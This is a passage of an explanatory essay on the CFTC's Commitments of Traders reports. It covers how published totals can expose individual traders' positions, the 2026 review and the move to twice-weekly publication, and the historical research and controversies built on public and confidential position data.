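The p-percent rule starts from the contributor best placed to guess, which is usually the second largest. Call the total *T*, the largest position *x₁* and the second largest *x₂*. The second trader can subtract its own position and estimate the largest at *T* − *x₂*. That guess is too high by whatever the remaining traders hold, which is *T* − *x₁* − *x₂*. The total is unsafe if this error is less than *p* percent of the largest position:

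*T* − *x₁* − *x₂* < (*p*/100) × *x₁*

The table shows four invented versions of a managed-money category, each with 6,000 long contracts. It applies a minimum count of four, a dominance limit of 75 percent for one trader, and a *p* of 10.

| Long positions | Minimum count | Largest trader's share | Error in the best guess, against 10% of the largest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 700, 200, 100 | Safe | 83%, unsafe | 300 against 500, unsafe |
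| 3,000, 2,800, 100, 100 | Safe | 50%, safe | 200 against 300, unsafe |
| 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 | Unsafe | 33%, safe | 2,000 against 200, safe |
| 2,000, 1,800, 1,200, 1,000 | Safe | 33%, safe | 2,200 against 200, safe |

Under its published rules, the CFTC would report a total of 6,000 in every case and would hide the trader count only for the three equal traders. In the first market, the fund with 700 contracts can subtract them from the total and estimate the largest position at 5,300, only 6 percent too high, even though the reported count of four looks reassuring. In the second, the fund with 2,800 can estimate its rival's position at 3,200, about 7 percent too high.

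The concentration figures can fail too. In the invented market above, suppose the top four traders hold 47, 1, 1 and 1 percent. One of the traders with 1 percent can subtract its own share from the combined 50 percent and estimate the largest at 49 percent. That estimate is off by 2 points, which is less than 10 percent of the largest trader's actual share (4.7 points).

The p-percent rule fits futures best of the three because it measures how closely a rival can estimate a position, which is what matters to a trader who fears being squeezed. It can still be too strict, since a rival that learns somebody holds about 5,300 contracts may not know who it is. It can also be too lenient if a rival uses the same broker or talks to the same grain elevators, because it may then know more than its own position and estimate the trader's more accurately than the formula implies.

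### What a second table gives away

All three tests judge one table at a time. Suppose the last of those four markets, which passed them all, looks like this a week later:

| Fund | First Tuesday | Second Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 500 |
| B | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| C | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| D | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Published total | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| Published trader count | 4 | 4 |

The second table also passes. The largest trader now has 40 percent of the total, and the best guess is off by 1,500 contracts, above the required minimum of 180. The CFTC also prints the change between the tables, which is a fall of 1,500 contracts, all of it from Fund A. Fund B knows that it didn't trade. If it also knows that C and D follow fixed investment schedules, it can work out exactly how much A sold.

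The changes fail the p-percent rule. The total change is 1,500, the largest contribution is 1,500 and the second largest is zero, so the error is zero, which is unsafe at any value of *p*.

More frequent tables make it easier to infer a single trader's activity because fewer traders have time to act between tables. Suppose a category has five traders, and each has a 20 percent chance of changing its position in any half-week, independently of the others. When a half-weekly table shows activity, there is about a 61 percent chance that only one trader was responsible. Over a full week, each trader's chance of acting rises to 36 percent, and the chance that only one trader acted in an active week falls to about 34 percent. Real traders don't act independently, and a category with fifty of them would almost never have only one change its position, so the risk of exposing a trader is mostly in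 small markets.

### The 2026 review

On 30 April 2026 the CFTC asked for comments on changing the reports, its first such request since 2006. Chairman Michael Selig said the agency was acting after "significant outreach" to agriculture and other commercial users, according to Mondo Visione's copy of the press release, *CFTC Seeks Public Comment Relating To Commitments Of Traders Reports* (2026). Comments were due by 4 June.

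In the notice, the CFTC asked ten questions. Several were about whether to publish more than once a week, on which days, and whether a release on a day other than Friday would move prices more. Others were about shortening the delay, for instance by using Wednesday's positions in Friday's report. The CFTC asked whether either change would make it easier for readers to deduce who held a position and trade against the holder. It also asked how to weigh having less time to correct errors, whether 20 traders was the right threshold, and whether to treat binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, and other newer products differently.

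The National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA), writing jointly with the National Council of Farmer Cooperatives, asked the CFTC for two reports a week, a shorter delay, and as much daily information in each report as possible. NGFA members use the tables to decide when to hedge, and the association argued that markets can change direction between Tuesday and Friday. It also asked for total intraday trading volume, because the report omits positions that traders open and close on the same day. It discussed identification only briefly, saying it did not believe faster reports would endanger traders' anonymity and thought the CFTC could safely publish finer detail if it structured the data correctly.

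MFA, by contrast, wanted to keep the weekly Friday report. It said the CFTC should consider a second weekly report only after testing showed that the agency could handle Wednesday's positions by Friday without more errors or more risk to traders. MFA argued that in markets with few large traders, successive reports could let speculators reconstruct one trader's position, as the two invented tables illustrate. It also defended releasing the report late on Friday afternoon, when the commodity markets have nearly closed and everyone has the weekend to study the figures. A midweek release, it argued, could encourage traders to copy or bet against large positions the next day.

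The two groups were partly talking about different markets. NGFA's confidence is reasonable for corn, where speculators alone hold more than a million contracts on each side, including spreads. MFA's worry makes most sense for a product with barely 20 large traders. Neither group offered much evidence. NGFA didn't explain why anonymity would survive, and MFA described the danger in its letter but didn't name a trader whom the tables had exposed.

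As a remedy, MFA proposed that when a category has fewer than four traders, the CFTC move their positions into "other reportables" instead of publishing them separately. This is much closer to what statistical agencies do, because it hides the position as well as the count. But readers could still estimate some positions. If managed money falls from four traders to three, the category disappears and "other reportables" grows by roughly what the three hold. A reader who subtracts that increase from the previous week's managed-money total gets an estimate of what the departing fund held, though changes in other traders' positions make it less accurate.

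FIA, the brokers' association, took a position in between. It supported publishing Wednesday's positions on Fridays and later adding a Tuesday report of the previous Friday's positions, but it wanted the CFTC to introduce the changes in stages so that errors in one could be fixed before the next began. Ahead of both, it wanted the CFTC to split "other reportables" into proprietary trading firms (which trade their owners' money), individuals and family offices, and a remainder. MFA also wanted to split the category, which it said sometimes approaches a quarter of the large traders' positions.

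Smaller categories give readers more detail but make individual traders' positions easier to identify. FIA proposed applying the existing suppression rule to each new category. Its letter calls this a "4-or-fewer-traders" rule, but under the CFTC's wording a category with exactly four traders keeps its count. More importantly, the rule would hide only the number of traders, and their positions would still be published. If a small market had only one family office, the report would show that office's holding on its own line, so a finer split also needs something like MFA's merging rule.

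On 27 October 2026 the CFTC announced that it would publish its Commitments of Traders report twice a week by the end of the year. The release gave no specific start date, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC to Double Commitments of Traders Report Frequency by End of 2026* (2026). 东方财富网's *CFTC宣布重大调整* (2026), a Chinese report on the agency's statement, says the new schedule would begin in December, with tables at 3:30 p.m. on Wednesdays and Fridays. That report and Srinivasan's *CFTC to publish commitment of traders report bi-weekly after agricultural market feedback* (2026) both say the delay between the position date and publication would fall from three days to two. If the two-day delay applies to both releases, the Wednesday table will show Monday's positions and the Friday table Wednesday's.

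Selig said the idea came from farming interests and that the agency had taken their advice. The plan shortens the delay and doubles the frequency at the same time, although FIA had asked for stages and MFA for a trial. It also puts a release in the middle of the trading week, which MFA had warned against. The announced changes affect timing and leave the thresholds of 20 and four unchanged.

The new schedule had not started by early December. Thanksgiving delayed one release from Friday to Monday 30 November, and it used positions from Tuesday 24 November, according to EconoTimes' *Thanksgiving Shifted CFTC’s Weekly COT Report to Nov. 30* (2026). The next release, on Friday 4 December, still used positions from Tuesday 1 December, as the Treasury futures figures in 东方财富网's *CFTC：截至12月1日当周 投机者将CBOT5年期美国国债期货净空头头寸增加49,222手* (2026) show.

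## What the public totals have shown and missed

Most readers of the Commitments of Traders report have wanted a hint about where prices are going, but for decades it came out too late to help much. Before 1990, readers learned month-end positions on the 11th or 12th of the following month. The CFTC began publishing the report twice a month in 1990. In 1992 it moved to every two weeks and cut the delay to three business days, and in 2000 it moved to weekly reports.

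### Following the speculators

Some traders treat the large speculators as "smart money" and try to copy them. Sanders, Irwin and Merrin (2007), in *Smart Money?*, checked whether this would have worked in ten farm markets, including corn, soybeans, live cattle and three kinds of wheat. They used 616 weekly observations from 1995 to 2006. Their main measure of a group's position was its "percent net long":

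percent net long = (long − short) / (long + short)

By this measure, and leaving out spreads, the speculators in the corn table for 1 December 2026 were 10.6 percent net short.

The economists then tried to explain each week's price change, *R*, using earlier price changes and the group's earlier positions, *PNL*:

*Rₜ* = *α* + Σ *γᵢRₜ₋ᵢ* + Σ *βⱼPNLₜ₋ⱼ* + *εₜ*

A Granger test checks whether every *β* is zero, as it would be if positions added nothing to a forecast based on past prices. For speculators, the economists could reject that hypothesis only in soybeans, and only narrowly (p = 0.046, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in 22). Small traders' positions predicted nothing. Hedgers' positions did a little better, mainly in Chicago and Kansas City wheat, where hedgers tended to add long contracts before prices rose.

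The economists repeated the exercise with two other measures of position, for 90 tests in all. Ten were significant at the usual 5 percent level after rounding, while chance alone would produce four or five. Because the three measures largely move together, the excess over chance is weak evidence.

The test also favored the report by matching Tuesday's positions with price changes from that Tuesday onwards. Traders relying on the published table couldn't have seen those positions until Friday at the earliest.

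The reverse relationship was much stronger. Past price changes helped predict every group's positions in all ten markets. Speculators usually bought after prices had risen, which explains why charts of their positions look so persuasive. In corn, the correlation between the price and speculators' percent net long was 0.62, but the speculators were mostly following the price. *Smart Money* (Sanders, Irwin and Merrin, 2009), the journal version, reached the same conclusion.

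LeCompte's *Net Speculators Position as Futures Return Predictor* summarises a more favourable 2018 paper covering September 1992 to May 2018. Trading on speculators' net positions gave a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 0.55 before trading costs. The signal worked for commodities, currencies and stock indexes but not for bonds and other fixed-income futures. Pooling many markets over 25 years can reveal a faint tendency that would not show up in tests of one market at a time, but it would be of little help to a farmer deciding whether to hedge this week.

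### The minutes after a release

In stock-index futures, speculators' long positions and prices tend to rise in the same week. Speculators might be chasing prices, pushing them up for a while, reacting to the same news as everyone else, or trading on better information. Weekly data can't easily separate these explanations.

*Are Speculators Informed?* (Schwarz 2012) examines how prices react when the CFTC publishes its position data. The positions are three days old by then, so any immediate pressure from the trades has had time to pass, and if prices move in the minutes around publication, readers have probably learned something. Schwarz used minute-by-minute prices up to June 2010 for eight futures contracts on four American stock indexes and found a significant reaction. The earlier price gains also tended to last. She concluded that speculators had private information.

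The release result could also mean that readers reacted because they expected other readers to, whether or not the speculators knew anything. Either way, the totals moved prices in those markets, which gives some support to MFA's worry that a midweek release would encourage copycat trading. Her evidence comes from stock indexes, though, and in the farm markets any such reaction was too small or too irregular to show up in weekly prices.

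### One oil trader in July 2008

In July 2008 oil reached a record of more than $147 a barrel, and Congress was arguing about whether speculators were to blame. On 18 July the CFTC announced that it had moved certain energy positions from the commercial to the non-commercial category. According to the CFTC's *About the COT Reports*, a special call had shown that hedging was not a significant part of the trading.

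The published figure for speculators' share of open interest in NYMEX crude futures and options on 15 July was revised from just over 38 percent to 48 percent, according to a Reuters story that a member of a traders' forum pasted into mokwit's thread *48% of Crude positions held by speculators* (2008). No trading caused the increase. The Wall Street Journal put the new share at 49 percent, according to an extract in EconomPic Data's *Oil and Futures Speculation Redux* (2008).

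The CFTC declined to name anyone, but its tables showed that the number of traders in the affected categories had changed by one. In August the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, identified the trader as Vitol (Kwiatkowski, *Vitol Reclassified by CFTC as ‘Non-Commercial’ Trader, WSJ Says*, Bloomberg). The next day, the Washington Post's *A Few Speculators Dominate Vast Market for Oil Trading* (Cho, 2008) described Vitol as a private Swiss energy conglomerate that had held 11 percent of NYMEX oil contracts at one point in July. It presented the firm as having gained enormous sway over the market without regulators' knowledge.

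Ronald Ripple, an energy economist, disputed the press accounts in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Have oil futures traders driven up the market?* (2008). The CFTC had published its 15 July figures under both the old and new classifications, so he could subtract one from the other and recover the trader's position:

| Contracts counted | Long | Short | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures only | 150,716 | 146,856 | 3,860 long |
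| Futures and options | 326,648 | 330,741 | 4,093 short |

The trader held about 11 percent of the market on each side, but its net position, including options, was about 0.1 percent. Nearly all of its positions were spreads between delivery months, so it had little at stake if all oil prices rose together.

The CFTC also revised a year of past reports. Mosler Economics' *Re: CFTC reclassifies crude oil position* reproduces an email from an analyst who had kept the original figures and compared them with the new ones. The trader's spread position had grown from about 190,000 contracts in July 2007 to 320,000 a year later, with a small net short position left over every week. The analyst called the comparison "a little sneaky" and doubted that CFTC staff had meant to reveal so much. The corrected totals let readers who had the old ones reconstruct a year of one firm's trading, and a few weeks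 later the press published a name. Neither the 20-trader threshold nor a hidden trader count protects against that kind of comparison.

The analyst still thought that such a large build-up must have disturbed the market at least somewhat. Ripple thought the trader was probably helping hedgers by taking the other side of their trades in different months. The totals couldn't show who was right, because they combine all the months, and a trader with almost no net position overall can still dominate a single month. Combining the months may also explain the Post's statement that by 6 June the firm had bet on rising prices with contracts for 57.7 million barrels, which otherwise fits poorly with a net short position every week.

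The economist James Hamilton raised a similar question in Econbrowser's *More speculation about those oil speculators* (2008) about which contracts the Post had counted. He also objected to the Post's comparison of the 57.7 million barrels with daily American oil consumption. Open interest is an amount at one moment and consumption is a rate, so the comparison depends on the period chosen. The position equals about three days of American consumption, or less than 1 percent of a year's.

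Hamilton complained more broadly that the categories reveal little about traders' motives. An oil refiner hedging its costs will also have a view about prices, and a pension fund may buy commodities to protect itself against inflation. On this view, finding a trader in the wrong category is not in itself alarming.

The Post's claim about regulators' ignorance also needs qualifying. The contracts were on NYMEX, where brokers had to report large positions every day. But the CFTC had misjudged the purpose of the contracts, because it normally relied on what traders said about their own business.

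The Post also reported that financial firms speculating for themselves or their clients held about 81 percent of NYMEX oil contracts. Ripple replied that this could not be right, since the CFTC's tables showed commercial traders holding 45.6 percent of the long side and 48.4 percent of the short side. The two were probably counting different groups, as the Post's figure seems to include swap dealers, whom the CFTC counted as commercial.

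Four Democratic senators asked the CFTC's inspector general to investigate why a CFTC-led report of 22 July came out before the agency had finished reviewing the information it had requested from traders that summer. The report had found that speculators were not "systematically" driving oil prices.

### Splitting the categories

The same problem had already appeared in grain markets. Open interest in corn stayed between 500,000 and 700,000 contracts until mid-2003, then passed 2 million in late 2006. Many traders attributed the rise to index funds, which buy a fixed basket of commodities and hold it whatever the price. Sanders and colleagues could not tell whether they were right, because the CFTC had classified some of these investors as commercial and others as non-commercial.

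In January 2007 the CFTC began publishing a weekly supplement on index traders in 12 farm commodities. It showed that index traders held roughly 12 percent of open interest in corn and 21 percent in Chicago wheat, and that about 95 percent of their positions were long. It did not show whether their trading had raised prices, and it left out oil, so it was no help in the 2008 dispute over oil prices.

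The CFTC's next fix was to split large traders into four groups, starting with 22 physical commodity markets in September 2009 and extending to the rest in December. The agency also began publishing special-call data on swap dealers and index traders quarterly, according to Energy Risk's *CFTC implements COT report changes*. In 2010 it added the separate report for financial futures, and that December it published the report's data back to June 2006.

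The new categories did not end the reclassifications. In August 2009 staff moved some copper positions from non-commercial to commercial, and in November they moved some from swap dealers to the producer group. In 2013 they moved some cocoa positions to commercial. The CFTC acknowledges that it cannot know whether all of a trader's activity fits the trader's assigned category.

New products can also bring in traders the CFTC knows nothing about. When bitcoin futures entered the report in December 2017, the agency had no updated Form 40s for the people trading them. It classified the traders it knew nothing about as "other reportables", according to its *Historical Special Announcements*, so that category includes some traders whose business the agency hasn't yet learned. MFA complained in 2026 that the category sometimes makes up nearly a quarter of large traders' positions. It says the CFTC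 could divide the category using forms the agency already holds.

### Weeks without a table

On 2 February 2023 the CFTC announced that a problem at an outside service provider was preventing some brokers from sending timely data. The provider was ION, a software firm hit by a cyberattack. The report due on 3 February appeared on 24 February, when its positions were 24 days old. Six more came out late, and the CFTC cleared the backlog on 21 March. Staff adjusted open interest to a best estimate for several markets.

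The regulator lost information too, because the brokers' confidential reports were late or wrong. It lost data again in November 2011 after the collapse of MF Global, a broker that had been a major source of the CFTC's data. The agency left six energy markets out of one week's report while the broker's clients' accounts were moving to other firms. A broker's failure can therefore leave the figures incomplete or wrong just when readers want to know who is exposed.

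Since 2011 the CFTC has said it will not publish its report for any week when a government shutdown sends staff home on a Wednesday, Thursday or Friday, even if brokers are working normally. It suspended the report in December 2018 and announced a catch-up schedule on 30 January 2019. In autumn 2025, one report came out 47 days late.

A late report loses most of its value to hedgers. The NGFA already considers a Tuesday figure stale by Friday. Researchers can still use reports published late, but a grain elevator can't use them for hedging decisions it had to make in October.

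MarketPulse's market commentary *When the radar goes dark* reports that when the 2025 data returned, they showed managed-money traders had moved quickly into a heavily long position while small speculators sold as prices rose. The commentary calls this a crowded trade that built up while the report was unavailable. It doesn't show that the missing report caused the crowding, or that prices would have behaved differently with it.

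The CFTC's notices don't measure the effect on markets either. A fair test would be difficult because the ION attack disrupted brokers' own work as well as the report, and the 2025 shutdown halted other government statistics that traders use. A study could compare trading costs and price swings in markets with enough large traders to appear in the report with those in similar markets just below the threshold. But small markets differ from large ones in other ways, and the wider disruption would have affected both.

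The forecasting research suggests the loss may have been modest in ordinary weeks. Prices stayed public throughout, and speculators in most farm markets tend to buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, so a trader could guess roughly which way speculators' positions had moved. The guess would fail when speculators did something unusual, which is when the real figures would have been most valuable.

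Errors are a smaller but more frequent problem. In September 2018 the CFTC published wrong shares for the largest traders in its older report and took five days to correct them. In March 2019 one broker's reporting problem left positions out of 22 markets, including corn, gold and Treasury notes. The planned shortening of the publication delay to two days will give staff less time to catch such mistakes.

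### Checking a claim, finding a trader

The totals have been most useful when people disagreed about groups of traders. Readers could use the index supplement to check how much of the wheat market index funds held, and Ripple could test newspaper claims about oil against tables anyone could download. His subtraction also showed that a firm with 11 percent of the contracts had hardly any net stake in the oil price. Readers can make such checks without trusting the traders or the newspapers, but they do have to rely on staff having classified the traders correctly.

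The public totals did not identify individual dangerous traders. Before the July 2008 correction, the oil trader's contracts were counted in a commercial group that held more than half the market, and readers could not pick them out. Figures for the four largest traders could have shown that someone held a large position, but not who held it, in which month, or what offsetting positions they had elsewhere. Amaranth was even harder to see in 2006 because its ICE positions were outside the reporting system. The CFTC learned what the oil trader was doing by demanding information from it directly, and only then changed the public total.

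## What regulators learn in confidence, and what secrecy costs

The confidential reports identify each large trader, so regulators can use them to investigate whether a few people moved a price. They first did so on a large scale after the wheat market of early 1925.

### Eight wheat traders

Chicago wheat rose from about $1.10 a bushel in June 1924 to $1.80 in December, and the May 1925 future passed $2.00 at the end of January. In March it fell by more than 50 cents. The Senate called for an investigation, and the Department of Agriculture's Grain Futures Administration, a forerunner of the CFTC, examined trading from 2 January to 18 April. In May the Secretary of Agriculture, William Jardine, blamed a few professional speculators and a rush of public buying but lacked firm evidence for convictions, according to a cable in the Hawera Star's *Wheat Market* (1925).

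Hoffman (1941) summarised the investigators' findings in *Grain Prices and the Futures Market*. Thousands of people were speculating in wheat, but only 302 had positions that reached 100,000 bushels, equal to 20 of today's contracts. Together they held 32.8 percent of the long side and 12.8 percent of the short side. The individual records showed that eight traders, who each held at least 2,000,000 bushels at some point, caused most of the changes in the group's position, while the other 294 made small, random changes. A published total would not have shown this difference.

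The group's combined position peaked on 12 January, 16 days before the price did, and hit a low on 5 February, six days before the price did. The lead disappeared in March and April, and Hoffman found no other case as clear in 13 years of records, so the pattern may not show foresight.

He then looked at the 15 days on which at least one of five traders changed position by 2,000,000 bushels or more. These are some of them, with the numbers that the investigators used in place of names:

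| Day in 1925 | Net trades | May wheat price |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | No. 12 sold 5,700,000 bushels | Down 2 cents |
| 6 February | No. 12 bought 2,000,000 | Down 6 cents |
| 27 February | No. 12 sold 3,600,000 | Up 1 cent |
| 13 March | No. 10 sold 3,000,000 | Down more than 14 cents |
| 17 March | Nos. 5 and 10 sold 5,325,000; No. 12 bought 3,200,000 | Down more than 11 cents |

On 12 of the 15 days, the price moved in the same direction as the trading. If the two were unrelated and each day were a coin toss, the chance of 12 or more matches would be less than 2 percent. Hoffman doubted that the traders had predicted the price changes. If they had, they could have traded a day earlier on better terms. Four of the five also misjudged the market over the whole period. He concluded that their orders helped to move the price.

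His explanation begins with a broker who has to buy 500,000 bushels. The broker bids for perhaps 50,000 at a time, and the price rises unless enough sellers appear at once. Other traders notice the buying, guess who is behind it, and either join in or raise their asking prices. A large order can therefore move the price more than its size alone would suggest.

Hoffman gave less attention to the possibility that the traders were reacting to the price. A trader who sells after the price falls in the morning will also appear to have traded with the market that day, and daily records can't show which came first.

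The government's two later studies followed wheat trading through 1926. In the May 1926 future, the combined position of eight leading speculators had a +0.69 correlation with the price. For customers of 15 firms that served mainly small and medium-sized traders, the correlation was −0.74. These customers tended to sell as prices rose, contrary to the popular belief that small traders chase a rising market. Both figures compare slow-moving series, which can appear closely related by accident.

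Duvel and Hoffman (1928), in *Major Transactions in the 1926 December Wheat Future*, explained why they needed reports on individual accounts. In August 1926 open interest grew while prices fell, which suggested new short selling. But the totals combined hedgers, small speculators and people who bought and sold within the day, so they didn't show who was selling. Duvel and Hoffman used reports on accounts of 500,000 bushels or more to pick out 42 large speculators whose positions they could follow from day to day.

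Iorgulescu, Pütz and Siklos (2022), in *“Evil” Speculators?*, later assembled daily data on Chicago wheat and corn futures for most of the years between 1921 and 1939. They modelled how the size of price swings changed over time and found no evidence that speculators' position changes made the swings larger. This doesn't directly contradict the 1925 study, because a test on whole classes of traders over many years can easily miss what a few traders did on a few days.

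### From the wheat studies to the 1936 Act

The wheat studies didn't lead directly to a law. In late 1925 the head of the Grain Futures Administration, J. W. T. Duvel, wanted exchange committees to limit speculators' positions and support lowering the reporting level from 500,000 to 200,000 bushels. *The United States Federal Government and the Making of Modern Futures Markets* (Saleuddin, 2017), a history based on the exchange's and the regulator's archives, finds that the exchanges' lobbying and a business-friendly White House left new legislation little chance for years. The law changed only after the Depression, when the regulator allied with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful farmers' lobby.

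In Saleuddin's account, the data from 1925 and 1926 played a key role in drafting the 1936 rules. That year's Commodity Exchange Act let regulators limit the size of speculative positions. They set the first limit for grain in 1938 at 2,000,000 bushels, the same size that had distinguished the eight traders of 1925. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the studies influenced the figure.

The records also gave Congress a reason to keep speculators in the market. A survey of open contracts on 29 September 1934 found wheat hedgers long 19 million bushels and short 128 million, so other traders had to be long the 109 million difference. Much of the 1936 Act therefore protected small speculators. For example, brokers had to keep customers' margin apart from their own money and couldn't secretly take the other side of a customer's order.

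The economist Holbrook Working disagreed with the regulator's conclusions. According to *Clashing Analyses of Speculation and the Early Regulation of US Futures Markets* (Berdell and Choi, 2018), he thought tighter trading rules would be counterproductive and wanted officials to use their discretion, guided by the price differences between neighbouring delivery months. Those prices were public, so anyone could check a judgment based on them, whereas only the regulator could check one based on the traders' files.

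### Index funds in the 2008 boom

The same problem returned when people blamed index funds for the rise in food and oil prices. In May 2008 the hedge fund manager Michael Masters told a Senate committee that money following commodity indexes had grown from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260 billion by March 2008. He argued that this buying had pushed prices far above what supply and demand justified.

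Economists could test part of this claim with public data. One tool was Working's speculative index, which measures how much speculation a market has beyond what it needs to balance its hedgers. With *H* for hedgers, *S* for speculators, and *L* and *S* as subscripts for long and short:

*T* = 1 + *S*ₛ / (*H*ₗ + *H*ₛ) when hedgers are net short

*T* = 1 + *S*ₗ / (*H*ₗ + *H*ₛ) when hedgers are net long

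For the corn figures of 1 December 2026 given earlier, leaving out spreads and small traders, *T* is 1 + 304,307/1,839,388, or about 1.17. If 250,000 of the commercial group's long contracts belonged to swap dealers and were counted as speculation, hedgers would become net short and *T* would rise to about 1.24. *T* therefore depends on a classification that readers of the older report can't check.

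*The Adequacy of Speculation in Agricultural Futures Markets* (2008) made this kind of adjustment for index funds in farm markets. In most of these markets, short hedging had grown at least as much as long speculation, and the adjusted measures stayed within their historical ranges. This suggests that index funds were often taking the other side of hedgers' sales, but it doesn't rule out a temporary effect on prices.

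There was no weekly table of index traders' positions in oil, so outsiders had to estimate them. Kansas City wheat belonged to only one of the two main commodity indexes, so they could use the published wheat position and that index's formula to work out how much money followed the index, and then how much of it was in oil. For example, if wheat makes up 1 percent of an index and oil 40 percent, a $500 million wheat position held by index traders implies a $20 billion oil position. A $50 million error in the wheat figure would change the oil estimate by $2 billion, and the method fails if some investors buy wheat alone.

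The categories introduced in 2009 didn't completely solve this problem. As the CFTC explains, some swap dealers do no index business, and some pension funds buy futures for their index investments directly, so they are counted in other categories.

In June 2008 the CFTC instead made a special call to swap dealers and index funds. Its staff report that September put total index investment at $200 billion on 30 June, of which $161 billion was in commodities traded on American futures markets. The oil figures were the most surprising:

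| | 31 December 2007 | 30 June 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel | About $96 | About $140 |
| Index investment in oil, in dollars | $39 billion | $51 billion |
| Index investment in oil, in futures-equivalent contracts | 408,000 | 363,000 |

The value of the index investment rose by about 30 percent, but only because oil had become more expensive. The number of contracts fell by 11 percent during one of the steepest price rises on record, which is strong evidence against the idea that index buying drove the last stage of the oil boom. The survey used month-end figures from December 2007, so it couldn't show whether earlier buying had raised prices in 2004 or 2006.

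In response to the special call, dealers also named more than 550 swap clients. Staff found 18 non-commercial traders, in 13 markets, who would have exceeded a speculative limit or an exchange's review level if they had held all their futures and swaps on an exchange. Public totals could not have shown this, because each client's swaps reached the futures market as part of a dealer's position.

Daily files on individual traders allowed closer tests. Aulerich, Irwin and Garcia, in *Bubbles, Food Prices, and Speculation* (2014), used the CFTC's confidential records on index traders in 12 farm markets from 2004 to 2009. The files listed positions by delivery month and let the economists estimate index positions for the years before the public supplement began, when much of the funds' growth took place.

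They used Granger tests, described in the last section, to ask whether index positions helped predict the next days' prices. For changes in the funds' overall positions, they found a significant effect in only 3 of the 12 markets. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in index positions went with a fall in returns of about two hundredths of a percent. For wheat at $6 a bushel, that is about an eighth of a cent, and a bubble would have meant a rise instead of a fall.

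They also studied the "roll", when index funds sell contracts that are about to expire and buy later ones. For the roll, they found significant effects in 5 markets, and the estimated effect on returns was negative in all 12. One possible reason is that index funds announce their roll dates in advance, so other traders can prepare to take the other side.

Brunetti, Büyükşahin and Harris, in *Speculators, Prices, and Market Volatility* (2016), used CFTC data from 2005 to 2009 to compare the daily positions of hedge funds, swap dealers and other groups with prices in markets including crude oil and corn. Hedge funds tended to trade in the same direction as prices, as in 1925, but their activity was associated with smaller price swings afterwards. Swap dealers' trading was largely unrelated to the size of price swings.

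These results don't settle the matter, because Granger tests look for effects over days and could miss a slow pressure on prices that built up over years. In *Investor Flows and the 2008 Boom/Bust in Oil Prices* (2014), Kenneth Singleton estimated index positions from the farm data and found that their growth over several months did help to predict oil prices. Sceptics replied that such estimates match the CFTC's surveys poorly.

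The outcome mattered because the CFTC was proposing to limit speculators' energy contracts. The Cato Institute's *No Theory No Evidence No Problem* attacked the plan as a response to an unproven problem. The better data mostly favoured the sceptics, but few people could repeat the tests because checking Hoffman's or Aulerich's results required the regulator's permission.

### J. Aron's exemption

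Confidentiality has also hidden the regulator's own decisions. In 1991 J. Aron, the commodity trading arm of Goldman Sachs, wanted to sell a large pension fund a swap that would pay the return on a commodity index. The index included corn, soybean and wheat contracts, which all had federal limits on speculative positions. J. Aron would lose money on the swap if prices rose, so it planned to buy futures to offset any losses. That October the CFTC agreed to treat those purchases as hedging, which exempted them from the limits.

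J. Aron did have a risk to hedge, but it came from a financial bet, not from a business that grew, stored or used grain. The limits would have applied if the pension fund had bought the same futures itself, but through a dealer it could gain as much exposure as the dealer was willing to sell. Other dealers obtained similar exemptions. In 2009 the Senate subcommittee that had investigated Amaranth found that some index traders had permission to hold up to 53,000 wheat contracts, when the standard limit was 6,500.

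Readers could not see the change in the weekly tables, which still counted swap dealers in the commercial group. Michael Greenberger, who directed the CFTC's trading and markets division in the late 1990s, told the journalist Matt Taibbi that even he and the agency's chair at the time, Brooksley Born, had not known about the letter.

According to Taibbi's *The Great American Bubble Machine*, published in Rolling Stone in 2009, a congressional staff member learned of such letters by chance in 2008, when CFTC officials mentioned them at a briefing. The staff member asked for a copy, and the officials said they would have to clear it with Goldman Sachs first. They handed it over after the bank agreed.

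The record of who knew what is therefore roughly this:

- **1991:** J. Aron and the CFTC officials who handled its request
- **Late 1990s:** not the head of the responsible division or the agency's chair, by Greenberger's account
- **May 2008:** the general practice was public, since Masters criticised the dealers' "swaps loophole" in his Senate testimony
- **2008:** congressional staff, who obtained the 1991 letter
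- **March 2009:** readers of a CFTC consultation paper, which described the case without naming the firm

Taibbi's article is polemical, and his account of the briefing depends on an unnamed source. The CFTC had reason to be cautious, because an exemption request can reveal a firm's business and clients. But the letter was 17 years old and recorded a legal interpretation that affected the whole market. The agency could have published its reasoning with J. Aron's name and positions removed.

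Once the exemptions became public, people could argue about them. The CFTC withdrew two related letters to index funds in August 2009, and in 2020 it adopted a rule to end such exemptions for swap dealers from 2023.

### A research programme that stopped

Outsiders can learn from confidential files through academic research without seeing the names in them. The CFTC's Office of the Chief Economist used to bring in visiting scholars, who could work with trading records under the agency's confidentiality rules and publish general results.

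In early December 2012 The New York Times reported on a paper by Andrei Kirilenko, the CFTC's chief economist, and two academics, Matthew Baron and Jonathan Brogaard. The paper used confidential trading records for a popular stock-index future to estimate how much high-speed traders earned from slower investors. Later that month, lawyers for CME Group, which runs that market, complained to the CFTC that outside academics had been using its customers' confidential data. The agency stopped the outside scholars' work and held back publications while it reviewed the matter.

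In a review published in February 2014, the CFTC's inspector general reported that the paperwork for bringing in visiting scholars had faults and that a research programme had largely stopped.

CME had a fair point about privacy, since Section 8 protects traders' business as well as their names. It also had a commercial interest in complaining, because high-speed firms are among its most active customers and the research made them look bad. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives. Either way, a complaint from a company that the CFTC regulates interrupted research on that company's markets.

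Some work on the confidential data was still published. In 2017, Kirilenko and three co-authors published a Journal of Finance study of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when stock-index futures plunged and recovered within minutes. But a 2019 version of the paper on high-speed traders' profits, with a fourth author, used trading records from the Swedish stock market instead. The dispute over the CFTC data is a likely reason for the switch, though this is an inference.

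### What firms get in return

When the reporting rules took effect in 1923, members of the Chicago Board of Trade feared that the information would reach other traders, and some talked of closing the exchange in protest. But according to Saleuddin, members came to prefer giving their records to the government rather than to exchange committees, where their competitors sat. In the mid-1920s the exchange wanted access to the government's data. Duvel did not feel obliged to share it, though he later passed on the evidence in the strongest cases.

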